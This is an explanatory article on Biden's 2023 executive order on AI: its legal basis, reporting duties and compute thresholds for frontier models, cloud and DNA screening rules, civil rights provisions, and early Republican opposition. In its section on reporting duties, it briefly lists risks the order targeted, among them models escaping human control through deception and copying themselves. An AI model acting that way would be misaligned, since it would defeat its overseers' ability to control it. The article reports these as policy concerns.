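# The repeal of the Biden executive order on AI and party politics in US federal AI safety policy

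## Executive orders and US federal AI policy before October 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a directive on artificial intelligence (AI), on 30 October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that revived part of Biden's by letting companies submit frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, for government examination before release. People disagree about why Biden's order was revoked and whether its safety measures would have lasted longer if they had been issued separately.

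The order set standards in eight areas, including security, privacy, civil rights and the interests of workers, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Critics of that breadth blame the repeal on bundling, which means putting measures with different purposes and supporters into one legal instrument, so that they are kept or repealed together. Trump instead objected to regulation in general. In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order on state AI laws, he described the Biden order as "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry". The order's contents may also have hardly mattered, since new presidents often cancel the orders of a predecessor from the other party.

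### Executive orders, agency rules and statutes

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to federal agencies. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), an introduction from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. No statute gives the president a general power to issue such orders either. An order has the force of law only if it rests on a power the president already has under the Constitution or an act of Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to avert the effects of a strike. The Supreme Court struck the order down because it found that neither the Constitution nor an act of Congress authorized it.

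On AI policy, a president can generally tell agencies how to use AI, what to study and what guidance to write, within the powers and budgets Congress has given them. The president generally needs a statute to make a private company do something, and Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for that purpose.

An executive order does not expire when the president who signed it leaves office, but a successor can cancel it immediately with a new order, without consulting Congress or the courts. Richards gives the example of an April 1992 order by President George H. W. Bush that required most federal contractors to post a notice that employees did not have to join a union. Clinton revoked that order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's revocation in February 2001, and Obama revoked the younger Bush's revocation in January 2009. According to the U.S. Code, the Biden order on AI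 was also revoked by a later order, through a single item, lettered (ggg), in a list in Trump's Executive Order 14148.

A new president must still act to undo a predecessor's order. Wilhelm, also of the Congressional Research Service, quotes an adviser to George W. Bush who in 2008 described a new order on budget earmarks as one that "future presidents have to repeal or live with". When Obama revoked two of Bush's orders on rulemaking in 2009, he separately instructed agencies to rescind the rules, guidelines and policies that had put those orders into effect. What an agency has done under an order may therefore outlast the order, at least until someone undoes it.

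Agency rules are harder to remove than executive orders. An agency can write binding rules for private parties where a statute authorizes it to, and the Administrative Procedure Act normally requires it to publish a proposal, take public comments and give reasons for the final version. Repealing a final rule generally requires the same steps, and a court can set the repeal aside if the agency skips them or reasons badly. A rule that is still only a proposal lacks this protection. Biden's Commerce Department, for example, proposed a rule on reporting by AI developers, and the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, expected its requirements to last unless the next administration scrapped the proposal.

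A statute is the most durable of these instruments because only another act of Congress can change it. Congress can also write an existing order into law so that a later president cannot revoke it. It never did this for the Biden order, so any part of the order that agencies had not yet turned into a final rule, a contract or finished guidance depended on who held the presidency.

### The Defense Production Act

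The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president steer private industry for national defense. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three titles still in force. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains general provisions, including the power to demand information.

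That power is worded broadly. Under the U.S. Code section titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, the president may obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and may also require reports, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The president may do this only to administer or enforce the Act, but in 2003 Congress added that the power extends to studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Such studies give the government a reason to question companies even when it has no contract or dispute with them.

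Before using the power, officials have to define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. If a company ignores a subpoena, a federal court can order it to comply and punish disobedience as contempt. Willfully refusing to provide what the section requires is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is too small to deter a large AI company, though the risk of prison might deter its executives. Information that a company supplies in confidence stays confidential unless the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defense.

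Lawyers disagree about whether Congress meant these powers to apply to AI models. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes Title VII as a set of miscellaneous provisions meant to help administer the Act and argues that using it to govern frontier models conflicts with that minor role. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, raised a similar objection to Biden's use of the law. By contrast, Bullock (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, placed the Act among the most promising powers the government already had. Both readings have some merit. A survey of which companies are training very large models looks much like the industry studies that the 2003 amendment describes, but a standing duty to report safety test results for each model is harder to fit within the law. No court settled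 the question before Trump revoked the order.

The titles of the Defense Production Act grant different powers, though people often speak of "invoking" the act as if it were one thing. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) points out that Biden used the Title VII power to collect information, not the Title I power to compel contracts. He calls the reporting duties far more modest than Title I compulsion, and notes that Republicans attacked them as overreach anyway.

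Republicans did not generally object to the Defense Production Act. Trump and then Biden used it during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2025 Trump invoked it again for mineral production, in an order that also authorized the head of a federal development bank to carry out industrial base assessments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration's Invocation of the Defense Production Act for Mineral Production*. The Act has always needed periodic renewal. A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April 2026 to advance a bill that would renew it for five years, but the full Congress has so far passed only shorter extensions. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding bill that Trump signed on 2 September, moved the Act's expiry to 11 December 2026. Any reporting duty that rests on the Act alone therefore depends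 on Congress renewing the Act, even if no one revokes the order behind the duty.

### AI policy before the parties divided

Until 2023, there was little partisan division over federal AI policy. The Obama administration was cautious about regulation. Its October 2016 report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, recorded a consensus among public commenters against broad rules for AI research or practice. Trump's first administration took much the same approach and added more structure.

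Trump signed *Executive Order 13859* in February 2019. It set up the American AI Initiative, which was mostly about research funding, access to government data and computing power, and training. It also gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards, 180 days to plan the government's part in developing standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI systems. The White House budget office had to write guidance for agencies on regulating AI, including possible ways to lower barriers to the technology while protecting civil liberties, privacy, "American values" and security.

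The second order, *Executive Order 13960* (2020), set nine principles for civilian agencies' own use of AI. Their AI had to be lawful, accurate, secure and understandable to its users, and it had to respect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Agencies had to test their systems regularly and be accountable for them. Each agency also had to prepare a yearly inventory of its uses of AI, except classified and sensitive ones, and make it public where possible. Agencies had to fix or retire any application that did not comply with the order. The order did not cover defense and national security systems.

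A Democratic Congress and president later built on Trump's 2020 order. A law that Biden signed in December 2022, reproduced in a note to the U.S. Code, instructed the Office of Management and Budget to consider the order's principles when it wrote guidance on government AI. Agencies also kept counting their AI uses, and MeriTalk reports that the total rose from 757 in 2023 to more than 1,700 by the end of 2024.

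The NIST AI Risk Management Framework has a similar history. Its legal basis is the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which, according to the U.S. Code, became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defense bill. Congress passed the bill over Trump's veto, which was unrelated to AI. The Act directed NIST to develop a voluntary framework that organizations could use to find, measure and handle the risks of AI systems. NIST published the first version in January 2023, two years into Biden's term. The framework's list of the qualities of trustworthy AI includes safety and security alongside privacy and the management of harmful bias, so the October 2023 order was not the first federal document to combine these subjects.

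When Trump revoked the Biden order, Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told MeriTalk that the agencies' work under it had been "largely in line" with Trump's own first-term priorities. That is a fair description of the parts about how the government buys and uses AI, but not of the order's demands on developers, since neither of Trump's orders called for private companies to report anything about their models. The civil rights language in the 2020 order also mainly bound agencies to respect existing law, whereas the Biden administration made preventing discrimination by AI a goal in its own right. Still, the first-term record shows that words like "trustworthy" and "civil rights" did not yet mark an AI policy as Democratic, and that partisan coding, the process by which a policy comes to be seen as one party's property whatever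 its content, came later.

### Two strands: discrimination and catastrophe

Two lines of policy grew up separately under Biden before they met in one order. The older of them concerned harms that AI was already doing. On 4 October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a non-binding document which set out five protections that people should have when automated systems affect their lives:

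- systems that are safe and effective
- protection from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unjustified differences in how software treats people according to race, sex, disability and similar traits
- control over personal data
- notice that a system is in use, and an explanation of what it does
- the option of a human alternative, and someone to turn to when the system fails

The typical case was a program that screens tenants, sorts job applicants or decides on benefits. Such programs can do damage without being very capable, and many are simple by current AI standards. The Biden order's equity provisions are those of this kind, aimed at discrimination and civil rights.

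ChatGPT came out eight weeks after the Blueprint, and attention moved toward the companies building the largest general-purpose models. In July 2023 seven of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test their systems before release, partly with outside experts, for security risks that included biological and cyber risks, and to share with governments and one another what they learned about managing those risks. They also promised to protect their unreleased models from theft and to report publicly what their systems could and could not do. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, signed up in September.

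These promises were forerunners of the order's catastrophic-risk measures, which were aimed at large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. Members of both parties had raised such concerns. In June 2022, Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced a bill on global catastrophic risks that they presented partly as a defense against the abuse of AI.

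The two strands involved different experts, and one concerned decisions about individuals while the other concerned the capabilities of a handful of very large models. They overlapped somewhat, since the companies' commitments of July 2023 included research on bias, discrimination and privacy, and the first of the Blueprint's five protections was about safety. By the autumn of 2023, neither strand was binding. A company could release a frontier model that it had not tested for biological or cyber risks, and no federal rule written for AI required it to tell the government.

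## October 2023: what the Biden order required and why its parts were combined

The Biden order introduced a reporting requirement for the largest AI models. Section 4.2, as published in the Federal Register, gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing these models or had shown that they intended to. The rest of the order's 36 pages covered many other subjects, including tenant screening, visas, medical errors, robocalls and the hiring of government data scientists.

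### What developers had to report

The reporting duty covered dual-use foundation models, the order's term for broadly capable models that could seriously endanger security, the economy, or public health or safety. A model met the definition if it had all of these features:

- It learned from broad data.
- It generally used self-supervision, which means learning from the data itself, for instance by predicting the next word of a text, without labels that people have added.
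- It had at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- It worked in a wide range of contexts.
- It performed very well at tasks that pose one of those serious risks, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order gave three examples of dangerous abilities. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to produce or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might find and exploit software flaws automatically across many targets, or escape human control through deception or concealment. Safeguards did not exempt a model, so developers had to report even one trained to refuse questions about weapons. In a speech two weeks after the signing, Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that users had broken many safeguards within days or weeks of a model's release (Cuéllar and Prabhakar,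 *The Future of AI Governance*, 2023).

Companies had to keep the government informed about any training under way or planned, and about how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how they guarded them, since anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Companies also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behavior, and describe what they had done to make the model safer.

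NIST had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. Until then, a company had to report the results of any tests it had run on four subjects:

- help for non-state groups in developing, acquiring or using biological weapons
- the discovery of software vulnerabilities and ways to exploit them
- the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- the model's ability to copy or spread itself

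This wording required companies to disclose their tests, but did not clearly require them to run any. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, described the duty more strongly in a June 2024 interview with the Washington AI Network (2024), saying that the Defense Production Act held companies accountable for "actually doing the safety tests". He also said that the order did not limit what they could develop. That fits the text better, since section 4.2 gave no official the power to approve, delay or block a release.

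The order's general definition of red-teaming mentioned "harmful or discriminatory outputs", so NIST could also have asked for bias tests. But the four subjects on the interim list all concerned security or loss of control. The compulsory part of the order therefore had almost no equity content at first, and the White House could have issued it alone with little rewriting.

The order directed NIST to write guidelines and build test methods. The Commerce Department then set up the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a body within NIST that tested frontier models, to do much of this work. Buchanan and Prabhakar later credited the order with creating AISI, though the order does not name it.

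### The compute thresholds

Nobody can tell before training exactly what a model will be able to do, but its developer can estimate how much computation the training will take. The order therefore used compute thresholds, amounts of computation above which a rule applies. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, reports were due for:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros)
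- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations
- any computing cluster in a single data center with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, and with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second

Any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a cluster had to report the cluster's location and total computing power.

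A common rule of thumb helps to show how large these numbers are. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. About two of the six go into making a prediction and four into working out how to correct it. For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens of training data, the sum is:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

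That is less than two-fifths of the general threshold, so the developer of this very large model would not have had to report anything. With the same number of parameters, the model would have had to be trained on about 41 trillion tokens to exceed the threshold.

The number of chips required depends on their speed. A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform up to about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly used for training. Large training runs reach perhaps 40 percent of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 10^26 operations would take one chip about 2.9 million days. A company with 10,000 chips would need more than nine months, one with 25,000 chips about four months, and one with 100,000 chips about a month.

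The cluster threshold was high by comparison. At 10^15 operations per second per chip, a cluster needed 100,000 chips to reach 10^20. A company could therefore train a reportable model on 25,000 chips without having a reportable cluster. It could also stay below the cluster threshold by spreading its machines over several sites. The order did not specify which kind of arithmetic counted. Many chips run about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so 50,000 chips might have been enough if 8-bit operations counted.

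The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. On the same assumptions, 100 chips would reach it in about a month, and a university or a small company could afford that. The order gave no reason for the difference, but a specialized model can presumably become dangerous in its own field with far less computation than a general one.

Compute is an imperfect measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less of it. Prabhakar said in her speech that the company MosaicML had spent $450,000 on a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-3, which had cost more than $4 million to train. With a fixed threshold, increasingly capable models would fall outside the duty each year, so the order required the Commerce Department to update the technical conditions regularly.

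### Cloud customers and DNA synthesis

A foreign group can train a dangerous model without its own data center by renting computing power from an American cloud company. The order addressed this through a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate foreign transactions during a declared emergency. It relied on an emergency declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity from abroad. Trump had extended the emergency measures to cloud services on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, so this part of the Biden order built directly on one of Trump's. In a message to Congress, printed as *House Document 118-75*, Biden described the cyber threat as continuing and said he was imposing additional record-keeping and reporting requirements to address it.

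The Commerce Department had 90 days to propose rules requiring cloud providers to name any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks and to disclose the training run. Providers would also have to cut off foreign resellers that refused to supply the same information. Within 180 days, the department had to propose further rules requiring providers to ensure that foreign resellers verified their foreign customers' identities and recorded their names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses.

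The interim test for foreign customers was narrower than the test for American developers. A foreign training run counted only if it used more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster that met the 10^20 threshold. A foreign customer could therefore have trained for four months on 25,000 chips without triggering a report, while an American developer doing the same would have had to file one.

The measures on DNA synthesis dealt with a later step, when someone tries to turn a design into a physical organism. Laboratories can buy custom-made DNA from suppliers, and someone intending harm could buy parts of a pathogen the same way. The executive order gave Prabhakar's office 180 days to write a framework for screening DNA purchases. The framework had to include criteria for recognizing dangerous sequences, methods for checking customers and a process for reporting suspicious activity. NIST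 was to develop technical specifications with the industry, and the Department of Homeland Security was to stress-test the screening and report on the results every year.

Agencies that funded life-science research had to require their grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers had no direct duty to follow it. One that refused would lose those customers but could still sell to privately funded laboratories. The requirement needed no new law because the government was only setting conditions on its own money.

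### The rest of the order

Section 7 of the order contained most of the equity provisions. The attorney general had to bring together the heads of the federal civil rights offices and report on the use of AI in sentencing, bail, parole, policing and forensic work. Other departments had to write guidance on tenant screening, hiring by federal contractors and the software that states use to decide who receives benefits. The benefits guidance had to cover appeals to a human reviewer.

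The remaining sections were more varied. The one on workers ordered studies of job losses and advice for employers on surveillance and pay. The innovation section included measures to make it easier for foreign AI experts to get visas, a pilot of shared computing resources for researchers and support for the use of AI in clean energy. It also directed agencies to promote competition, including by helping small firms. The health department had to plan for the safe use of AI in hospitals and set up a program to track clinical errors. The education department had to write resources for schools.

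The order required the White House budget office to set minimum safeguards for government AI systems that affected people's rights or safety. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer. The order also discouraged agencies from banning generative AI outright, so its rules for agencies promoted the technology as well as restricting it.

| Section | Main purpose | Main measures | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|---|
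| 4.2(a)–(b) | Catastrophic risk | Reports on large models and clusters | Developers and cluster owners, through the Defense Production Act |
| 4.2(c)–(e) | Catastrophic risk | Reports and identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Cloud companies, once Commerce made final rules |
| 4.4(b) | Catastrophic risk | Screening of DNA orders | Federally funded researchers, through grant conditions |
| 4.1, 4.3, 4.4(a), 4.6–4.8 | Mostly catastrophic risk and security | Testing guidance, infrastructure reviews, a study of openly available models | Agencies |
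| 4.5 | Fraud and deception | Methods for labeling AI-made content | Agencies |
| 5 | Innovation, immigration, competition | Visas, research computing, help for small firms | Agencies |
| 6 | Workers | Labor-market studies, advice for employers | Agencies |
| 7 | Civil rights | Guidance on housing, hiring, benefits and criminal justice | Agencies |
| 8 | Consumers, patients, passengers, students | Health and education plans | Agencies; independent regulators only encouraged to act |
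| 9 | Privacy | Review of purchased personal data, privacy research | Agencies |
| 10 | Government use | AI officers, minimum safeguards, hiring | Agencies, and vendors through contracts |
| 11 | Foreign policy | Standards and cooperation with allies | Agencies |
| 12 | Coordination | White House AI Council | Agencies |

The order could only encourage independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, to act, because its definition of "agency" excluded them. Much of the civil rights guidance was meant to explain laws that already bound landlords, lenders and employers. Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that AI was "not a get-out-of-jail-free card" for discrimination in housing or health care. He also said the administration might need to update some regulations.

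The Biden order's new federal duties for private companies were mostly in the parts about catastrophic risk. The developer of a model above the threshold had to report to the government, whereas a company that sold biased hiring software to private employers had no new obligation. Critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, was a partial exception. The order asked officials to turn safety guidelines for operators into binding rules where they could, though that would have taken further action by regulators.

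Readers at the time also noticed that little of the order applied directly to companies. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classifies the order as applying primarily to the government (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*). *On the Executive Order*, a commentary based on a reading of the whole text, concluded that the order mostly demanded reports, nearly all from within the government, but added that these could lead to regulation later.

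### How much of the order concerned catastrophic risk

*By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counted 150 requirements on federal bodies in the order. It put 23 of these, or 15 percent, in a group that covers safety standards and testing, critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Twenty-one were about hiring and keeping AI experts in government. Civil rights was also among the largest single subjects.

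The percentages are correct, but the count is a rough guide. The group of 23 seems to include tasks that few people would call catastrophic-risk measures, since the infrastructure provisions included a Treasury report on cybersecurity in banking. The count also gives a duty to publish a report the same weight as the demand for information from developers. Stanford's page is inconsistent about which section had the most requirements. It is the safety section in the text, but innovation and government use in the chart captions. Together, these three large sections held about two-thirds of the total.

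Section 4, on safety and security, takes up a little under a quarter of the order's pages, and section 7, on civil rights, takes up about three pages. The reporting duty for developers and cluster owners, which became the best-known part of the order, takes up less than a page.

The deadlines suggest that the White House treated safety as more urgent than its share of the text implies. According to Stanford HAI, 90 percent of the requirements in the safety section had a fixed date, compared with 64 percent in the civil rights section and half in the sections on workers and privacy. In November 2023, a year before the election, the researchers suggested that the short deadlines might reflect a wish to get work done before Biden's term ended, since a new president could revoke the order.

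One equity requirement, however, applied to the whole order. Section 2 listed eight principles that agencies had to follow, as appropriate, in everything they did under the order. One was that AI policy must be consistent with the administration's "dedication to advancing equity and civil rights", and it cited Biden's February 2023 order on racial equity. This principle came before the first safety measure, and readers looking for signs of the administration's wider agenda could find one there.

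### The drafting, March to October 2023

The order grew out of several months of meetings. In March 2023, Prabhakar took a laptop into the Oval Office to show Biden what the new AI systems could do, according to Levy's (2024) Wired profile, *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*. In May, Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of the leading companies, and the voluntary commitments followed in July. Buchanan described the order as the next step, which used the Defense Production Act to legally require some of what the companies had promised.

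Biden consulted widely. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported in the Associated Press article *Biden signing new AI order* that his cabinet and his science advisers each discussed AI at two meetings. In June he told a group of civil society advocates in San Francisco, "This is important. Take as long as you need." The same month he discussed AI over lunch with Barack Obama, who also contacted company leaders, advocates and academics to inform the White House's approach, according to Good Morning America's *Obama helped President Biden draft AI executive order*.

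Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, told Boak and O'Brien that Biden was alarmed after seeing fake images of himself and his dog and learning that software could clone a voice from three seconds of sound. Biden and Reed had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, which Reed said gave Biden "plenty more to worry about". Most of these worries were about fraud and deception, and they led to the provisions on labeling AI-made content. They fell outside both the civil rights agenda and the main catastrophic risks. Reed's account explains why Biden wanted to act, but not why he put everything in one order.

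Different outside groups tried to influence different parts of the order. The best-documented contribution on safety came from RAND, a policy research organization. A letter to RAND that the Senate Commerce Committee published in 2024 cites Politico reporting that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were especially involved in section 4. The letter adds that the order adopted all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress. RAND's spokesperson described a smaller role, limited to initial recommendations for some provisions. The letter is hostile to RAND and may exaggerate its role. Both accounts describe RAND working on particular provisions, and neither credits it with the decision to issue a single order.

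Civil rights groups wanted the order to focus mainly on the harms AI was already causing. On 3 August, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2023) wrote to Harris about "centering equity, safety, and non-discrimination" in the order. The same day, nine organizations, including the NAACP and the Center for American Progress, asked Biden to make the AI Bill of Rights its centerpiece. They wanted agencies to use AI only if it had been shown to be effective, safe and nondiscriminatory (The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, *Civil Rights, Tech Groups Call on Biden to Protect Public*, 2023).

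In a passage quoted in Axios' *The coming clash over AI executive orders* (2023), the groups also made the practical argument that the federal government's own standards would influence the whole market, because it is the country's largest employer and one of the biggest buyers of technology. The Chamber of Commerce replied that making the Blueprint binding would not help American competitiveness.

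More than 60 organizations made a similar demand in September, in Advancing Justice – AAJC's *Letter to White House on "AI Bill of Rights"* (2023), and wanted the rules to cover contractors and grant recipients as well as agencies. Democrats in Congress repeated the request in October, in a letter that Senator Markey's office published.

They got part of what they wanted. The order required the budget office to draw on the Blueprint for the minimum safeguards that agencies had to apply, such as checking for discrimination, telling people that a system was in use and offering human review of adverse decisions. It did not make the whole Blueprint binding. Government contracts would later have to reflect those safeguards, but companies with no federal business did not have to follow them.

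### The case for one order

Prabhakar made the fullest official case for breadth in her November 2023 speech. She argued that AI could do both good and harm in almost every field. It could help biologists find cures or design new pathogens, and it could help banks process mortgage applications faster or build discrimination into their decisions. Because the technology was spreading quickly and becoming cheaper, a policy covering only the most expensive models would miss most of AI's effects.

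She also disputed that catastrophes are always sudden. An AI-assisted cyberattack or biological attack could cause a disaster within weeks or months, but false information could take years to destroy public trust. Bias could cause harm over decades, because a person who is refused a job or a mortgage has less to pass on to their children. On this view, an order that left out discrimination would have ignored one of the slower catastrophes.

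Harris made a similar argument in London two days after the signing, in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023). She asked whether it is not "existential for him" when a faulty algorithm removes an older man from his health plan. After other examples, including a father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, she concluded that AI safety had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". A White House background note, preserved by The American Presidency Project (2023), listed this as one of the speech's three goals and said that Harris wanted other countries to take the same approach. The administration was thus presenting protection against discrimination as part of AI safety while Britain was hosting a summit on the subject.

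These arguments stretch the words "catastrophic" and "existential". Courts and agencies can often correct a biased decision afterward, at least in part, but they cannot undo a pandemic. Still, a broad policy can be justified even if the two harms are not equally bad, because a government can have a duty to deal with both. People who were already losing jobs, benefits or their freedom because of faulty software had good reason to object if the government addressed only dangers that had not yet occurred.

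There were also practical reasons to handle the subjects together. Prabhakar compared the state of AI to medicine before clinical trials, when anyone could sell a potion and nobody knew what it would do. Regulators needed better ways to test AI, whether their concern was weapons, medical errors or bias, and the order gave NIST much of that work. A single document let the White House define its terms once, set a common timetable and put one council in charge. That mattered because, by Stanford HAI's count, the order gave more than 50 federal bodies the main responsibility for tasks. Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, recalled the president saying that they could not "move at a normal government pace", and one order was probably faster to draft and approve than several.

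The White House also had political reasons to issue a broad order. It was under significant pressure from Democratic allies, including unions and civil rights groups, Boak and O'Brien reported. An order confined to frontier models would have built on promises from large technology companies while leaving out most of what those allies had requested. It would also have fitted poorly with Biden's existing racial equity policy. *Next Steps to Advance Equity and Civil Rights in Artificial Intelligence*, from The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, warned that automated systems could "quietly undermine" that policy. Congress had little time left that year to pass AI legislation, according to Axios' *Biden pressured to make AI Bill of Rights binding policy* (2023), so groups left out of the order could not count on a law instead. A broad order gave more people a reason to support the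 work and to watch whether agencies did it.

The drafters did not see the combination as especially partisan. Shortly after Trump's election, Buchanan told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, that the order had made the AI Bill of Rights' vision more concrete, from health care to hiring to housing. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), he said he expected to disagree with Trump's team about how AI policy should apply to some domestic agencies, but he called the main ideas of the order and its companion document on national security "not particularly partisan". Prabhakar likewise told Hendrix (2024), in *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*, that she did not accept a choice between innovation and values, because the point of innovation was to improve people's lives.

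Most of these reasons support a broad policy more than a single document. Biden could have signed one order on frontier models and another on civil rights on the same day, with the same council overseeing both. Separate orders would have been more complicated to draft and would have had no extra legal protection, since a successor could cancel two as easily as one. But supporters of the safety measures could have defended them without defending the rest.

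The administration did use separate documents when it saw a reason to. Section 4.8 of the order left military and intelligence uses of AI to a national security memorandum, which Biden issued a year later. At the CSIS event, Buchanan's interviewer said a panelist thought the memorandum differed so much from the order and the AI Bill of Rights that another administration might have written it. Buchanan replied that the same people had written them and that the documents were consistent.

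## November 2023 to November 2024: how Republicans came to oppose the order

Some Republicans objected to Biden's AI policy before he signed the order. In January 2023 Frank Lucas and James Comer, the Republican chairmen of the House Science and Oversight committees, complained to Prabhakar that the AI Bill of Rights, a civil rights document, conflicted with the risk framework NIST was about to publish, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *House GOP committee leaders press White House on potential policy conflicts*. In September, while the White House was still drafting the order, Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota asked federal regulators to wait for Congress before restricting AI, as The Washington Times (2023) reported.

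After the signing, critics made four kinds of objection. They said that Biden had misused emergency powers, that the order burdened innovation and small developers, that it promoted "woke" or left-wing ideas, and that it would lead to censorship. These objections fell differently on the reporting duties and the equity provisions:

| Objection | Reporting duties for developers | Equity provisions |
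|---|---|---|
| Misuse of emergency powers | Main target, because Biden based them on the Defense Production Act | Hardly affected, because they did not rely on that act |
| Burden on innovation and small developers | Main target | Some critics feared that guidance on discrimination would grow into regulation |
| Left-wing content | Affected indirectly, through attacks on the people and donors behind AI safety policy | Main target |
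| Censorship | Critics feared that officials would use test results to put pressure on developers | Critics saw work on bias as a way to control what AI systems say |

### First reactions, October to December 2023

The day after the signing, the White House published a page of praise for the order that quoted six members of Congress, all Democrats (White House, 2023). One of the six, Senator Richard Blumenthal, said the order mirrored "our bipartisan framework", a plan he had written with the Republican Josh Hawley. The page also quoted union leaders and civil rights groups, who praised the parts on workers and discrimination.

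Business groups had mixed reactions to the order. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce liked the plans to attract skilled workers and speed up technical standards. Joshua Bolten, a former chief of staff to George W. Bush who led the Business Roundtable, said his members appreciated the administration's focus on AI. But The Washington Times (2023) reported that NetChoice, a trade group whose members included Amazon, Google and Meta, warned of "a knee-jerk reaction to wrap AI in red tape". All three companies had made the voluntary commitments that the order built on, and the chief legal officer of Google's parent company appeared on the White House page.

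Senior Republicans in Congress criticized the order but did not reject all of it. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, agreed with Biden that Congress should pass a privacy law but feared that the order would impose "unnecessary and duplicative regulatory burdens", according to FedScoop's *House Energy & Commerce Chair Critiques Biden's AI Executive Order* (2023). A month later she criticized the order's use of the Defense Production Act, objecting to Biden's priorities as much as to his stretching of the law. She called his use of the act inconsistent, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023), because he had used it on AI developers but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production.

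Senator John Thune of South Dakota attacked the order in a speech on 28 November. He said that the order empowered agencies to regulate all AI systems, even the algorithms that recommend films on Netflix (Office of Sen. John Thune, *Bipartisan AI Bill Promotes Transparency and Encourages Innovation*, 2023). He exaggerated, since the reporting duties covered only very large models and computing clusters. He also said that executive orders were a poor way to regulate because a new administration might well reverse them.

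Thune did want some regulation, and objected to Biden's method and the breadth of the order more than to safety rules as such. He and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had introduced a bill that would require companies using AI for important decisions in critical infrastructure to certify that they met testing standards. The Biden order imposed no such duty directly, so Thune's bill was stricter in that respect, although he described his approach as a light touch.

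Nancy Mace of South Carolina, who chaired the House Oversight subcommittee on technology, held a hearing on the order on 6 December. In the House Oversight Committee's *Mace Opens Hearing on White House Policy on AI* (2023), she stressed the need to recruit AI experts, which was one of the order's aims. Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, later recalled that some of the witnesses Republicans had invited called the order and the budget office's draft guidance for agencies "important steps".

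Donald Trump had already promised, at a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on 2 December 2023, to cancel the order on his first day back in office and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens". According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*, he also claimed that Alejandro Mayorkas, the secretary of homeland security, had used AI to censor political speech. The order asked for ways to label AI-made content, and its opening paragraph listed disinformation among the harms that irresponsible use of AI could make worse, but it did not authorize anyone to remove speech. Trump's pledge was about censorship, while Republicans in Congress were mostly talking about regulation and presidential power.

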